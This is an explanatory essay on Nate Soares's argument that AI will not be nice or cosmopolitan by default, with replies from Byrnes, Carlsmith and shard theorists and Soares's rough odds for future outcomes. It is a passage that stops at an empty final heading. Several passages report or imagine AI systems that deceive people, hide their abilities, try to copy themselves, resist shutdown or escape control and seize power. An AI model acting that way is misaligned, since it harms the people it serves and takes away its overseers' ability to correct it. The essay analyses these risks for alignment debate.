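# Nate Soares on whether AI would be nice or cosmopolitan by default

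## What Soares claims, and the background to it

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Between October 2022 and May 2023 he published three posts on whether an AI would turn out kind, or would wish other minds well, without special effort by its makers. He thinks it would not. In his view, people care about one another, and some also care about animals and imagined aliens, because human evolution and culture happened to take a course that could have gone differently. An AI has a different history, so Soares expects it to care about others only if someone works out how to make it care, and he thinks nobody yet knows how.

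The claim matters most for superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Soares expects a superintelligence to get its way, so its values would determine what happens to everyone else. His claim is about what happens by default, with methods and understanding like today's. He does not say that a kind AI is impossible.

### The author and the three posts

Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he came to AI safety, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Nate Soares*. MIRI's *Our Team* lists him as the primary author of most of the institute's "agent foundations" agenda, which is mathematical research into how a reliable reasoning agent would work. He was MIRI's executive director when the first two posts appeared. Malo Bourgon took over the senior leadership role in 2023, on trial from February and officially in June, and Soares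 became president. The posts are informal essays with no experiments. All three appeared on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, and much of the criticism is in their comments.

In *Niceness is unnatural* (October 2022), Soares argues against the hope that an AI that grows up among other agents, and is rewarded for treating them well, might take kindness into its core goals much as people do. He tentatively attributes versions of this hope to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and advocates of shard theory, the view that a learner's values form piecemeal from whatever brought reward in particular situations. He replies that human niceness (a cluster of kindness, compassion and regard for what others want) depends on so many details of human ancestry and human brains that a different mind, trained differently, would probably end up with something else. He gives four arguments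 for this.

One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* objected to the title because niceness occurs often and reliably in nature, and proposed "contingent" instead of "unnatural". "Contingent" fits the argument better. If niceness is common among animals, this may count slightly against Soares, though those animals share ancestors and a kind of brain with each other, but not with any AI.

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* followed on 31 October 2022. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, expanded it from a shorter draft and some conversations, and came up with many of its main categories. It was meant to correct the impression that Soares opposes superintelligence as such. He claims that the best futures require a superintelligence with the right values, and that one built carelessly would leave the reachable universe close to worthless.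 He also gives rough odds for how well the future would go if humans, aliens or an AI with the wrong goals controlled it.

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the last and shortest of the three, dates from 31 May 2023. Soares wrote it to answer the charge of "carbon chauvinism", a prejudice in favour of creatures made of flesh. He claims that the wish for all sentient beings to flourish in their own ways is itself a human value, which an AI will not acquire merely by being intelligent. He says openly that he is stating this position, with the help of two parables, rather than arguing for it at length. His arguments are mainly in the earlier post on niceness.

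Soares restated the case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They moved much of the detailed argument into the book's online supplements.

### How an AI comes to have goals

Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system line by line. The system is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. The model produces an output. A formula, the loss, scores how far that output falls short of the one the engineers wanted. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

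new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

This procedure is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats it an enormous number of times. The loss depends only on what the model does, not on why it does it. A model that gives helpful answers because it cares about the user gets the same loss as one that gives them because they score well, as long as the two behave alike in training. Yudkowsky and Soares have this in mind when they describe AI minds as "grown rather than crafted" in the supplement *Human Values Are Contingent*.

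Their usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection selected human ancestors for one thing, how many copies of their genes reached later generations. Yet people do not pursue that as their goal, as Soares points out in another post, *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers*, and they regularly give it up for other things they value. He also makes a claim he admits is more controversial, that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The comparison shows that heavy selection for one result can produce a creature that wants other results. But it is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often gradient descent would do the same. Developers can also inspect the AI they are training and change the training, which evolution could not do.

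A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. In the supplement *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a trip to the shop. Someone who likes the taste of orange juice values it terminally, but opens the car door on the way to buy some only as a means of getting it. In humans the line is blurry. After a hundred trips, the driver may grow fond of the route for its own sake and miss it after moving to another city. Soares thinks humans came to value kindness in a similar way. It helped their ancestors form alliances and raise more children, and later generations came to value it for its own sake. An AI might learn that considerate behaviour is useful without ever coming to value it terminally.

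A misaligned AI is one whose goals are not what its makers would, on reflection, want. The term covers a wide range of goals and does not imply that the AI hates anyone. An extreme example is the squiggle maximizer, better known as the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent that fills the universe with something worthless to us because that is its goal.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a mind of any ability could in principle have almost any aim. It is the usual reply to the objection that anything clever enough to take over the universe would see that squiggles are pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If this AI keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to improve, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But when it examines its wish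 for giant cheesecakes, it finds that the wish leads to more of them, which is a success by its own standard, so greater intelligence gives it no reason to stop. The thesis covers only which goals are possible, not which ones training will tend to produce, and Soares tries to address that second question in the post on niceness.

That examination is a case of reflection, in which an agent reviews its own values and resolves the conflicts among them. Humans do this too, and sometimes change a great deal. A person who once saw no reason to care about slaves from another tribe may come to think that they matter. But an agent has to judge its values using values it already has, so a mind that begins with alien preferences will probably correct itself towards an alien end point. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the process to settle eventually into a "reflective equilibrium", where the core preferences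 stop changing. They also expect where it settles to depend heavily on small differences at the start.

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that a future lacking even a few components of human value would lose most of its worth, a claim called value fragility. On this view, nine-tenths of human values would not produce nine-tenths of a good future. The supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the standard example, in which a superintelligence has every human value except the liking for novelty. It finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this outcome likely, because engineers able to load everything except novelty could almost surely stop the AI before it escaped their control with the work unfinished. The example is meant to show how much one omission can matter when the agent is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants.

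Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a way to give human values to a machine even though they are intricate and people disagree about them. CEV is what a person or a species would want if it knew more, thought longer and were more what it wished to be. For example, a man who reaches for a glass without knowing that it holds poison does not, in this sense, want to drink. "Coherent" refers to the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would agree. An AI that aimed at CEV would not need a complete list of human values, only a goal that correctly pointed at the people who have them. In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this solvable in principle but a "pipe dream" with the systems that companies train now.

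### What Soares does not hold

CEV leaves room for values to change, and Soares wants them to. People who hear him warn about AI may miss this and assume he just favors his own species, because the dispute over AI and human survival already has two well-known sides. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed and replaced us, given that humans also succeeded earlier forms of life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking the side of humans.

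In the supplement *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they call a civilisation stuck forever with twenty-first-century values "outright dystopian". Soares had gone further in October 2022, writing that the best possible future would probably look unrecognisably alien and that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones. He also wrote that giving up superintelligence permanently would be a catastrophic mistake, because unaided human brains would realise only a small part of what the future could hold. He doesn't think a good future must consist of humans doing human things. He would count it as a win if the universe were full of strange minds having fun in ways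 he could barely follow.

Soares's disagreement with Sutton and Page is largely factual. They picture successors worth having, while he expects that a superintelligence built in a hurry would fill the galaxies with nothing of value, perhaps with no one conscious there. The disagreement is also partly moral, since he and Yudkowsky regard the killing of everyone now alive as a "grotesque tragedy in its own right", whatever came afterwards. They advise backing off from building superintelligence until people understand far better what they are making.

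### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether AI would be "nice" tend to slide between questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

Would an AI be nice in the way humans are? To be nice in this way, an assistant that could deceive its user with no risk of discovery would have to hold back because it cared that the deception would hurt her, not because it was following a rule about deception or feared being retrained.

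A superintelligence with cosmopolitan values would value a diverse future. If it reached an empty galaxy with room for many civilisations, it would want strange and varied minds to live there, enjoying things that neither it nor any human enjoys. A squiggle maximizer would use the galaxy as raw material for squiggles.

Even a small amount of care could be enough for an AI to leave humans alive. It could want almost the whole universe for some purpose of its own and still give up a billionth of it so that the people who already exist could live as they pleased.

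An AI might pass any one of these tests and fail another. It could spare the Earth out of some very slight concern and turn everything else within reach into squiggles. Humans would survive, but the outcome would be a disaster by cosmopolitan standards. It could also love diversity and still take living people apart because it thought the same matter would support happier or more interesting minds. Even human niceness doesn't guarantee the other two. Many people are kind to everyone they meet but don't care whether crystalline aliens thrive, and power has corrupted people who were kind before they had it.

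Soares answers no to all three, at least for an AI built with anything like current methods. His critics do not all reject the same answer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied at length under *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all, but not to the narrow claim in the title. Soares has not changed his position on that point. On the page *Resources for Chapter 5*, he and Yudkowsky include among their "relatively central points" that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

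## Why Soares expects AI not to acquire human niceness

### The hope he argues against

*Niceness is unnatural* argues against the hope that an AI trained among other agents might come to care about them. The argument for that hope starts from the fact that no superintelligence will begin fully formed. Some training process will produce it, and people will choose that process, perhaps with friendliness in mind. On this argument, there may be few ways for a young mind to do well among agents with desires of their own, and real care for them may be one of the common ones. That outcome isn't guaranteed, but it may be common enough that developers who aim for it could get roughly the AI they want.

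The evidence for the hope comes from human evolution. If faking care worked better than caring, sociopaths should have out-reproduced everyone else long ago, and they haven't. People are good at spotting cheats and those who want a deal but don't care about their partner, and such people do less well. So caring about others seems to benefit a person when others can check that the care is real. An AI that learned to care in this way might find human jokes and paintings dull, but that might be fine, because it would still cooperate with people and leave them a good share of the stars.

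Soares pieced this view together from his understanding of several people's ideas, so it may not match any of them exactly. The "shards" of shard theory are desires that become active in certain situations, as when seeing a friend cry makes someone want to help. A podcast interview with the shard theorist Quintin Pope (AXRP, 2023) raised the question of whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue one coherent goal or have a "mishmash" of such desires. Some of the desires in a mishmash might be kind.

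John Wentworth, one of the people Soares had in mind, was more cautious than the summary. He said in the comments that niceness and cooperation were more likely than human values as a whole to be "natural abstractions", meaning concepts that very different minds would all arrive at, such as the idea of a sphere. But he was not very confident of this, and he agreed with Soares that the human versions might be specific to a world populated mainly by human minds.

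### Other ways to win trust

Kindness presumably helped human ancestors form alliances and win trust. Soares's first premise is that other traits could do the same. Adopting some of another person's goals is one way to get that benefit, but Soares mentions others, such as a long record of honesty, a mind that others can read, and an immediate merger with potential allies.

Humans are bad at the last two. Nobody can show a business partner the inside of their head. An AI might be able to show another AI the program it runs on, and two AIs might combine into a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. If so, they would have less need to care about each other.

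This weakens the argument from sociopathy. That sociopaths haven't taken over shows that caring did well among humans, who have roughly equal power and judge one another by faces, gossip and past conduct, but not that it would do well among agents with better ways to check on a partner. Still, Soares establishes only that alternatives to kindness exist. He doesn't show that training would produce them first, and human ancestors could also build a reputation for honesty but became kind anyway.

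Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a hypothetical brain-like AI safe, had a different complaint. He agreed that running something like evolution on a population of AIs and hoping for niceness would be a bad idea, but he did not think that shard theory or Wentworth's proposal involved doing so. When shard theorists discuss humans, they mean what one person learns within a lifetime, and they had published a post arguing that evolution is a bad analogy for AI. Another commenter, who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts, also thought that repeating the ancestral selection pressures was hopeless. The commenter thought it was unnecessary too, because people can study the machinery behind human social instincts without repeating the evolution that produced it.

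That reply seems right but incomplete. If designers aim for kindness, it matters less that evolution could have found something else. But they still need to tell kindness from behaviour that resembles it, which a training score can't do. Soares also says that an AI may start out treating considerate behaviour as a means to reward. If it finds a better means before it comes to value the behaviour for its own sake, the kindness never forms.

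### The details of human niceness

Soares's second premise is that even if an AI solves the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' goals, it could do so in many ways, most of which people would not recognise as nice. These ways differ in how much of its partners' goals the AI adopts, how long it stays patient, how it defends itself against fakers and exploiters, which kinds of cheating it thinks matter, and where it draws the line between tolerating someone and befriending them. For example, an AI might care sincerely about a partner but still abandon them permanently after one missed deadline.

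He thinks we should expect this variety because niceness was only a side effect of selection for offspring, and such a side effect can probably take more than one form, depending on circumstances.

Soares's most worrying example is the way power corrupts people. Societies know to watch for this, but an alien mind might have a similar weakness with a different trigger. Its makers would not know to guard against that weakness and might discover it only when the AI turned on them.

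The reviewer of the shard theory posts answered that an engineer can ignore most of the history. DNA and scarce calories shaped the human mind, but reproducing human niceness would require understanding only the resulting mind. The reviewer didn't want to copy the everyday niceness of 2022, and worried much more about getting an AI to care about other agents for their own sake at all, which seemed to be one of the hard parts. The reviewer therefore disputes some of Soares's reasons but accepts his main claim that niceness won't happen by default.

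Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, works through what adapting the human design would involve. He describes four drives, each of which he treats as a kind of built-in reward:

| Drive | What feels rewarding |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | The thought that a friend feels good |
| Approval | The thought that a friend feels good about me |
| Schadenfreude | The thought that an enemy is suffering |
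| Provocation | The thought that an enemy is upset with me |

Byrnes thinks a designer should leave out the two that concern enemies. Evolution gave humans all four, so the ability to omit some is an advantage of engineering over imitating humans.

The remaining two, sympathy and approval, are hard enough to get right. Sympathy alone might produce an AI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would make them feel good. Approval works against this, because in humans it leads to pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect for what other people want. The designer has to balance the two, because an AI with too much sympathy pursues bliss above everything else, while too little sympathy has no effect. Byrnes expects that there is a workable range in between but doesn't know where it is.

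The AI would also need to apply these drives to the right creatures. Human brains seem to have built-in detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria. An AI whose detectors were too narrow might care about people as little as people care about bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

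Byrnes also considers power. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain of never getting caught, so honesty that depends on this fear would disappear. On further thought, he doubts that fear explains his own honesty, because he will openly disagree with people who he knows will think less of him for it. This suggests that he cares more about being an honest person than about approval. He concludes that some such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the mind develops in a certain way.

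This is a research programme for a kind of AI that does not exist yet. Byrnes says the central problem, what reward to write into the code, is unsolved. He starts by assuming that someone has already built a brain-like AI and that it behaves like a ruthless sociopath. He is more hopeful than Soares that studying the brain will help, and about as pessimistic about what happens without it.

### Empathy and the human brain

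Soares's third premise, which he finds plausible, is that people model others with the same parts of the brain that they use to model themselves. This would be efficient, since human minds are much alike. It might even be how self-awareness began, if our ancestors first evolved the ability to keep track of tribal politics and then applied it to themselves. Either way, my idea of your pain would have much the same format as my own pain, so imagining yours could easily hurt me.

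An AI might have no such overlap. It may have nothing that closely resembles emotions, and several separate parts of it may serve the functions that pain serves in people. Even an extremely accurate model of a suffering human would then not trigger anything that works like suffering in the AI. On this hypothesis, it would never develop empathy, even if its training rewarded the same behaviour that a human childhood does.

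Soares uses this account of empathy to show how a hidden detail of design can change what a mind learns from the same rewards. His case doesn't depend on the account, and he denies that it proves AIs will lack empathy. If empathy comes from somewhere else, that source will be some other detail that an AI may not share. He compares someone who knows only about human minds to someone who knows only about biology. The second person might expect every powerful vehicle to be soft inside and tasty when cooked, because horses are. Learning how engines work would correct that expectation.

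The reviewer accepted that empathy might depend on a particular design choice, but concluded that, if so, AI developers have learned something about what they need to build. The reviewer also expected developers to make similar choices anyway, partly because research was already heading that way and partly because machine learning tends to take easy shortcuts, such as using one model for oneself and others. This last point has some force, but the shortcut works for humans because they are similar to the people they model. An AI that is unlike people might predict them badly if it modelled them as versions of itself.

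Byrnes said in 2022 that he was spending about 80% of his time trying to understand the innate drives behind human social feeling. He hoped this would help build a science that could predict what an AI would end up wanting, given its drives and upbringing. He did not suggest copying the human drives exactly, partly because of Soares's point about empathy and partly because they might work properly only in a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family.

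### What reflection might do to niceness

Soares's fourth premise is that even if training makes an AI somewhat nice, the niceness may not last once the AI examines its own values. For example, developers might reward an AI for treating people well when all of those people happen to be in front of its camera. The AI might then develop a real wish to be kind that becomes active only when it can see a smiling human. If it later considered a plan that would harm people far away, it might notice that it doesn't mind, even though it would mind if they were in the room.

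The AI could resolve this conflict by deciding that distance makes no moral difference and extending its kindness to people it can't see. Or it could decide that it was mistakenly reacting to the people in the room because of a quirk of its training, and get rid of that reaction. Humans face a similar conflict, since many would jump into a pond to save a drowning child but do little for distant children. Some respond by giving more to charity. Soares sees no reason to assume that an AI would do the same, because the choice depends on how it settles conflicts, which may differ from how we do.

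In another of his examples, the AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless actions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It might then decide that the theory is right and replace its kindness with tools that bring the same benefits without making it care about anybody.

He admits that each of these stories is implausible on its own. His general point is that reflection can turn a small difference into a large one, and that the strongest desire doesn't always win. For example, a person may greatly enjoy sneering at a rival group and have only a slight doubt about it, yet eventually stop because of that doubt. Reflection improves the person in this case, but Soares thinks the same process could work against kindness.

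The main reply, according to the reviewer, is that an agent that values altruism for its own sake, and approves of valuing it, will try to avoid any change that it can see would destroy its altruism. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argued similarly in another exchange with Soares, about an AI that wants diamonds. Such an AI will reject new goals if it predicts that adopting them would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner also thought that the sneering example shows something narrower than Soares suggests. In his view, the person gives up the pleasure of sneering because it conflicts directly with other strong values, such as kindness, which they endorse on reflection. That is one understandable way to lose a value, and it doesn't imply that any value can disappear for obscure reasons.

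This reply works for an AI whose kindness is already strong and general. It doesn't help much with the AI in the camera example, whose kindness is not active when it thinks about distant people, so that AI may not object to losing it. The reviewer granted that it is probably not easy to connect a value to reflection firmly enough to preserve it, and Turner had listed this as a major open question. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether an AI's kindness would become general before the AI starts to revise itself.

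One commenter noticed that the whole argument depends on sensitivity, the claim that small differences in a mind lead to large differences in where it ends up, and asked for an argument for that claim in particular. It's a fair request. Soares supports it with examples, which show that high sensitivity is possible. They don't show how common it is. (Whether an AI might keep some slight respect for weaker beings through all this is a separate dispute, and so is Paul Christiano's argument that humans show such respect.)

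Byrnes raises a slower version of the same worry. An AI that wants both to make everyone feel bliss and to follow social norms might obey every norm while gradually shifting the norms towards bliss. He first thought this might be impossible to prevent in principle. He now thinks an AI that took pride in its conduct could notice the pattern and object to it, but he still thinks things could go wrong this way in practice.

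### Chatbots that already seem kind

Soares wrote his post in October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and it doesn't discuss language models. By 2025 the obvious objection was that ChatGPT and Claude are helpful nearly all the time. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why this shouldn't give people hope, Soares began with his usual comparison to human evolution. People behaved roughly as if they wanted many descendants until contraception gave them a choice, so the comparison suggests that good behaviour under familiar conditions is little evidence of an AI's goals.

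In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) assesses the evidence from chatbots in more detail. He was about to take a job at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had discussed these issues extensively with Soares. He thinks the comparison with evolution fails at an important point. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. But a language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it has to understand ideas like honesty and helpfulness early. It can understand them without caring about them, but understanding them makes it more likely that they will shape what it does care about.

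This is probably the best answer to Soares's second premise, because training does not have to fill in the details of niceness from nothing. It also weakens the third premise somewhat, since even a mind with a very different design may organise its behaviour around human concepts if it learned to think from human text.

Carlsmith adds that fairly basic methods, which train a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that people worried about AI often count failures as evidence but ignore successes. For example, they cite Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar cases since then as a sign that it is easier.

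The failures are still serious. Models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hidden their abilities and resisted being shut down. Carlsmith argues that they mostly did so for reasons a human can understand, such as finishing a task, trying to be helpful or harmless, or perhaps a plain drive to survive. As of November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. But some of the private reasoning that OpenAI and the testing group Apollo recorded in their work on scheming struck him as creepy and alien. He thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if people understood them properly.

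So Carlsmith partly accepts Soares's conclusion about niceness, but he disagrees about how much depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares picture an AI with many odd preferences, at least one of which has no natural limit, so the AI can always get a little more of what it wants by taking more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting more power doesn't determine what the AI will do. It may be fairly satisfied with what it can get by behaving well, and it may dislike the methods a takeover would require or fear failing. These motives can outweigh a modest ambition unless takeover has almost no downside for the AI. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume it has almost none, and he thinks this is a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes to use for safety research.

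He would therefore aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, whatever else they are like. The refusal should apply to the actions themselves, just as an honest person won't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. This motive doesn't have to match human ethics in every case. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make. Likewise, an AI with alien motives might be safe on the inputs it actually receives.

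That would be a way to live with Soares's conclusion, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it has problems. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money, and any rule against breaking the law will get in the way. A capable AI may find a plan that follows the rule but does something just as bad. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, some of which will allow no second attempt.

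The behaviour of current chatbots is decent evidence that training on human text produces behaviour organised around human ideas, which Soares's 2022 argument gave little reason to expect. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. A chatbot with no realistic chance of seizing power will often behave well whether or not it cares about anyone, and ordinary use seldom gives it the chance to rewrite its own values, the step Soares's fourth premise is about. Carlsmith himself thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power over people. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to stop doing so quickly.

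## Cosmopolitan value as a human value

### What the value includes

An AI without human kindness could still bring about a good future if it had cosmopolitan values and wanted all sentient beings, however strange, to flourish. Soares calls this wish a human value, and in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* he tries to explain why a human value can include caring about more than humans without contradiction.

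A cosmopolitan still prefers some goals to others. Someone with cosmopolitan values would be glad if a friendly, sentient and very odd alien species were going to settle a galaxy, but sorry if a squiggle maximizer were. Soares imagines finding a region overrun by "the Blight", which looks vaguely like life but isn't sentient. He would keep some of it in museums and clear away the rest.

A cosmopolitan also doesn't average everyone's goals. Suppose a species of ant-people is about to wipe out the Fuzzies, who haven't yet developed advanced technology. Averaging would mean caring less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people. Soares would still care about both, and would bargain with the ant-people for the Fuzzies' safety rather than fight, because war is wasteful. He doesn't insist on equal shares of the universe either. If humans could reach three times as much of it as their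 alien neighbours, he thinks they probably shouldn't give away a third of their stars to equalise their shares. He expects most of the value in a shared universe to come from the humans and their dealings with the aliens, which a critic could reasonably cite as a sign that he favours his own species.

Cosmopolitan value also differs from niceness towards a particular being. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Carlsmith describes niceness as responding directly to what the agents around you want. If they don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them. A strict utilitarian who only wants to maximize pleasure doesn't have this reason, and human bodies are an inefficient way to turn atoms into pleasure.

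Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. Someone who cares only about how much flourishing the universe contains will want to put those backyards to better use. A nice person will leave the owners alone, as they would a stamp collector, unless the owners are hurting somebody. Soares's outlook includes some of this niceness, since he wouldn't replace the ant-people with a species he liked better. But niceness can conflict with maximizing flourishing, and Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI sometimes forget niceness because they concentrate on what will fill the galaxies.

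### Why Soares calls it a human value

Soares likes vanilla ice cream, and he also wants everyone else to have ice cream that they enjoy. The second preference is about other people, but it is still his, and another mind could lack it. Soares says he would be fond of the ant-people even if they longed to lay eggs in his corpse and held back only because he was well defended. His goodwill doesn't depend on theirs, so he has no reason to assume that they share it.

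Soares also thinks cosmopolitan value is complex, even though its name is short. To state it precisely, someone would have to settle which things are sentient, what flourishing means for each of them, and what to do when they conflict. A mind with a different history would have to match a great many of these details to share the value, so Soares expects that a randomly chosen intelligent species wouldn't share it.

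Finally, Soares denies that any value system exists apart from minds. Suppose explorers found a pile of sand that happened to spell out a complete set of goals in Morse code. He doesn't think they would have any reason to adopt those goals, and he thinks the same of goals written in the heavens. When people call present human values flawed, they are judging them by a standard that human brains already point to in some way.

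It is hard to deny that we are the ones who hold the value, and Christiano called the literal claim in Soares's 2023 post trivially true. The denial of mind-independent values is more controversial, because many philosophers believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. But to disagree with Soares about AI, they would also have to believe that any sufficiently intelligent mind that learned these truths would act on them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the value is complex. This part has the same gap as his argument about niceness, because it applies to a mind picked at random, which is not how developers produce AI.

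### The two parables

Soares's 2023 post illustrates the position with two short stories. In the first, humans have reached the stars and meet the Ant Queen's Horde, whose drones say they would love to murder the humans and take their resources, but will trade instead because the humans are too powerful. The humans ask whether the drones are sentient. The drones say that the queen is, and don't see why it matters. When the humans ask why she would want them dead, the drones answer that she could then use their resources, and bill the humans for the answer. The humans ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, and the drones say no, "that's a you thing".

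The story is meant to refute the idea that a sentient AI would care about other sentient beings simply because it was sentient. It shows that a mind could have feelings and ignore everyone else's. Because it is fiction, it gives no evidence of how common such minds are.

The other story begins with an AI engineer who doesn't believe the AI will be obsessed with a single thing. A colleague answers that humans would look obsessive to a squiggle maximizer, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never spare one for squiggles. The engineer replies that the AI's values will at least be complex, and that complexity is valuable. The AI then escapes, burns every human for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet-shows in which vaguely human shapes perform strange dances. The shows are complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody watches them, not even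 the AI, which never had feelings and took itself apart long ago.

Soares argues against the idea that complex goals make a valuable future. Carlsmith has made the same point with plainer examples. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, and a screen of static keeps changing, but few people would want a universe full of either. Complexity may be necessary for a good future, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

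### Rough odds for the future

In 2022 Bensinger asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven classes and estimate how likely each was in several scenarios. For aliens who have built a superintelligence that shares their goals, Soares gives the first six classes, from best to worst, odds of 1:1:40:20:25:5, and gives the seventh almost nothing. The odds add up to 92, so the third class gets 40/92, or about 43%. For a misaligned AI, he gives odds of 1:9 between just two classes, a future of little worth with consciousness and one without.

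| Outcome | Meaning | Misaligned AI | Aliens with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | ~0 | 1% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | ~0 | 1% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a universe full of fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | ~0 | 43% | 21% |
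| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | Same value range as Conscious Meh, with little or no conscious experience | 90% | 27% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | ~0 | 5% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

"~0" means less than 0.5%, and some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Soares also considered humans with an aligned superintelligence and thought they would almost certainly reach a Strong Utopia. This nearly follows from the scenario's description, in which people have solved every problem of aiming the AI at what they would ideally want.

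The last column combines three possibilities. Soares guesses that humans who never built superintelligence would have a 50% chance of losing the universe to evolved aliens, a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI that aliens had built, and a 20% chance of keeping it. The alien-built AI accounts for about 27 of the 42 points for Unconscious Meh (30% of 90%). His pessimism is about AI rather than people, since he would give humans about a 68% chance of a Weak Utopia if they kept control.

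Soares calls all these numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". He expects he would find some of them inconsistent if he thought about them longer. The numbers are useful as a statement of his view but shouldn't count as evidence for it.

One commenter objected that a misaligned AI is bad by definition, so the question is trivial. Another replied that "misaligned" covers everything from an AI that does nearly what people want to one that does something wildly different. On that reading, Soares is making a real prediction, which expresses the claim of value fragility in numbers. He thinks near misses are so rare, or lose so much value, that a misaligned AI has almost no chance of producing a future as good as ordinary happy lives.

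### Why he ranks aliens above a misaligned AI

Aliens have about a 46% chance of producing a future that is at least Pretty Good, counting the top three classes together. They are also more likely than the AI to produce something worse than an empty universe. Soares attributes both to overlap with human values, because a creature that shares some of our concerns is more likely to affect what we care about, for good or ill. For instance, conscious aliens might be sadists, whereas squiggles don't suffer. He guesses that the overlap helps more than it hurts, but says he could easily be wrong.

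Soares expects our values to overlap more with those of aliens than with those of AIs, because evolution probably shaped aliens somewhat as it shaped us. An alien brain would probably have to grow from a compact set of genes, and its ancestors would probably have lived in societies. He thinks selection for leaving descendants over many generations is more likely to produce recognisable values than training an AI to win games that its makers chose as tests of intelligence. He doesn't suggest copying evolution by putting AIs in a pen and rewarding them for multiplying, because both the pen and the AIs would differ from the originals in too many ways.

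Training on games was a reasonable picture of AI in 2022, but it fits language models less well because they learn from human writing, which an alien would not have read. It is therefore no longer obvious that an alien's values would be closer to ours than an AI's, though learning from human writing doesn't guarantee that an AI shares human values.

His other reason is consciousness, which he suspects is an accident of human evolutionary history. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He thinks the share would be almost none rather than roughly one in a hundred, but he isn't sure of the theory behind that. He is less certain about aliens, and gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced species are sentient rather than few.

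Soares describes a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe until it is full of paperclips, to show that power doesn't require consciousness. The machine would appear to pursue paperclips with great skill, though it never thinks. The example shows that power without consciousness is possible, but the machine succeeds by having unlimited attempts. A real superintelligence would have to model the world and plan, which might involve consciousness. Soares says he has a partial theory of why modeling and planning don't involve it, but he chooses not to explain it fully, so readers can't check the 90% figure.

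This argument is also in some tension with his attitude to aliens. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is an "unconscious brother", a creature that feels nothing but has a fascinating culture and is worth having in the universe. If an unconscious alien can be worth having, the lack of an audience can't be the only thing wrong with the puppet-shows. His argument also requires the AI's creations to be uninteresting, which his critics deny.

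### Sutton and Hanson

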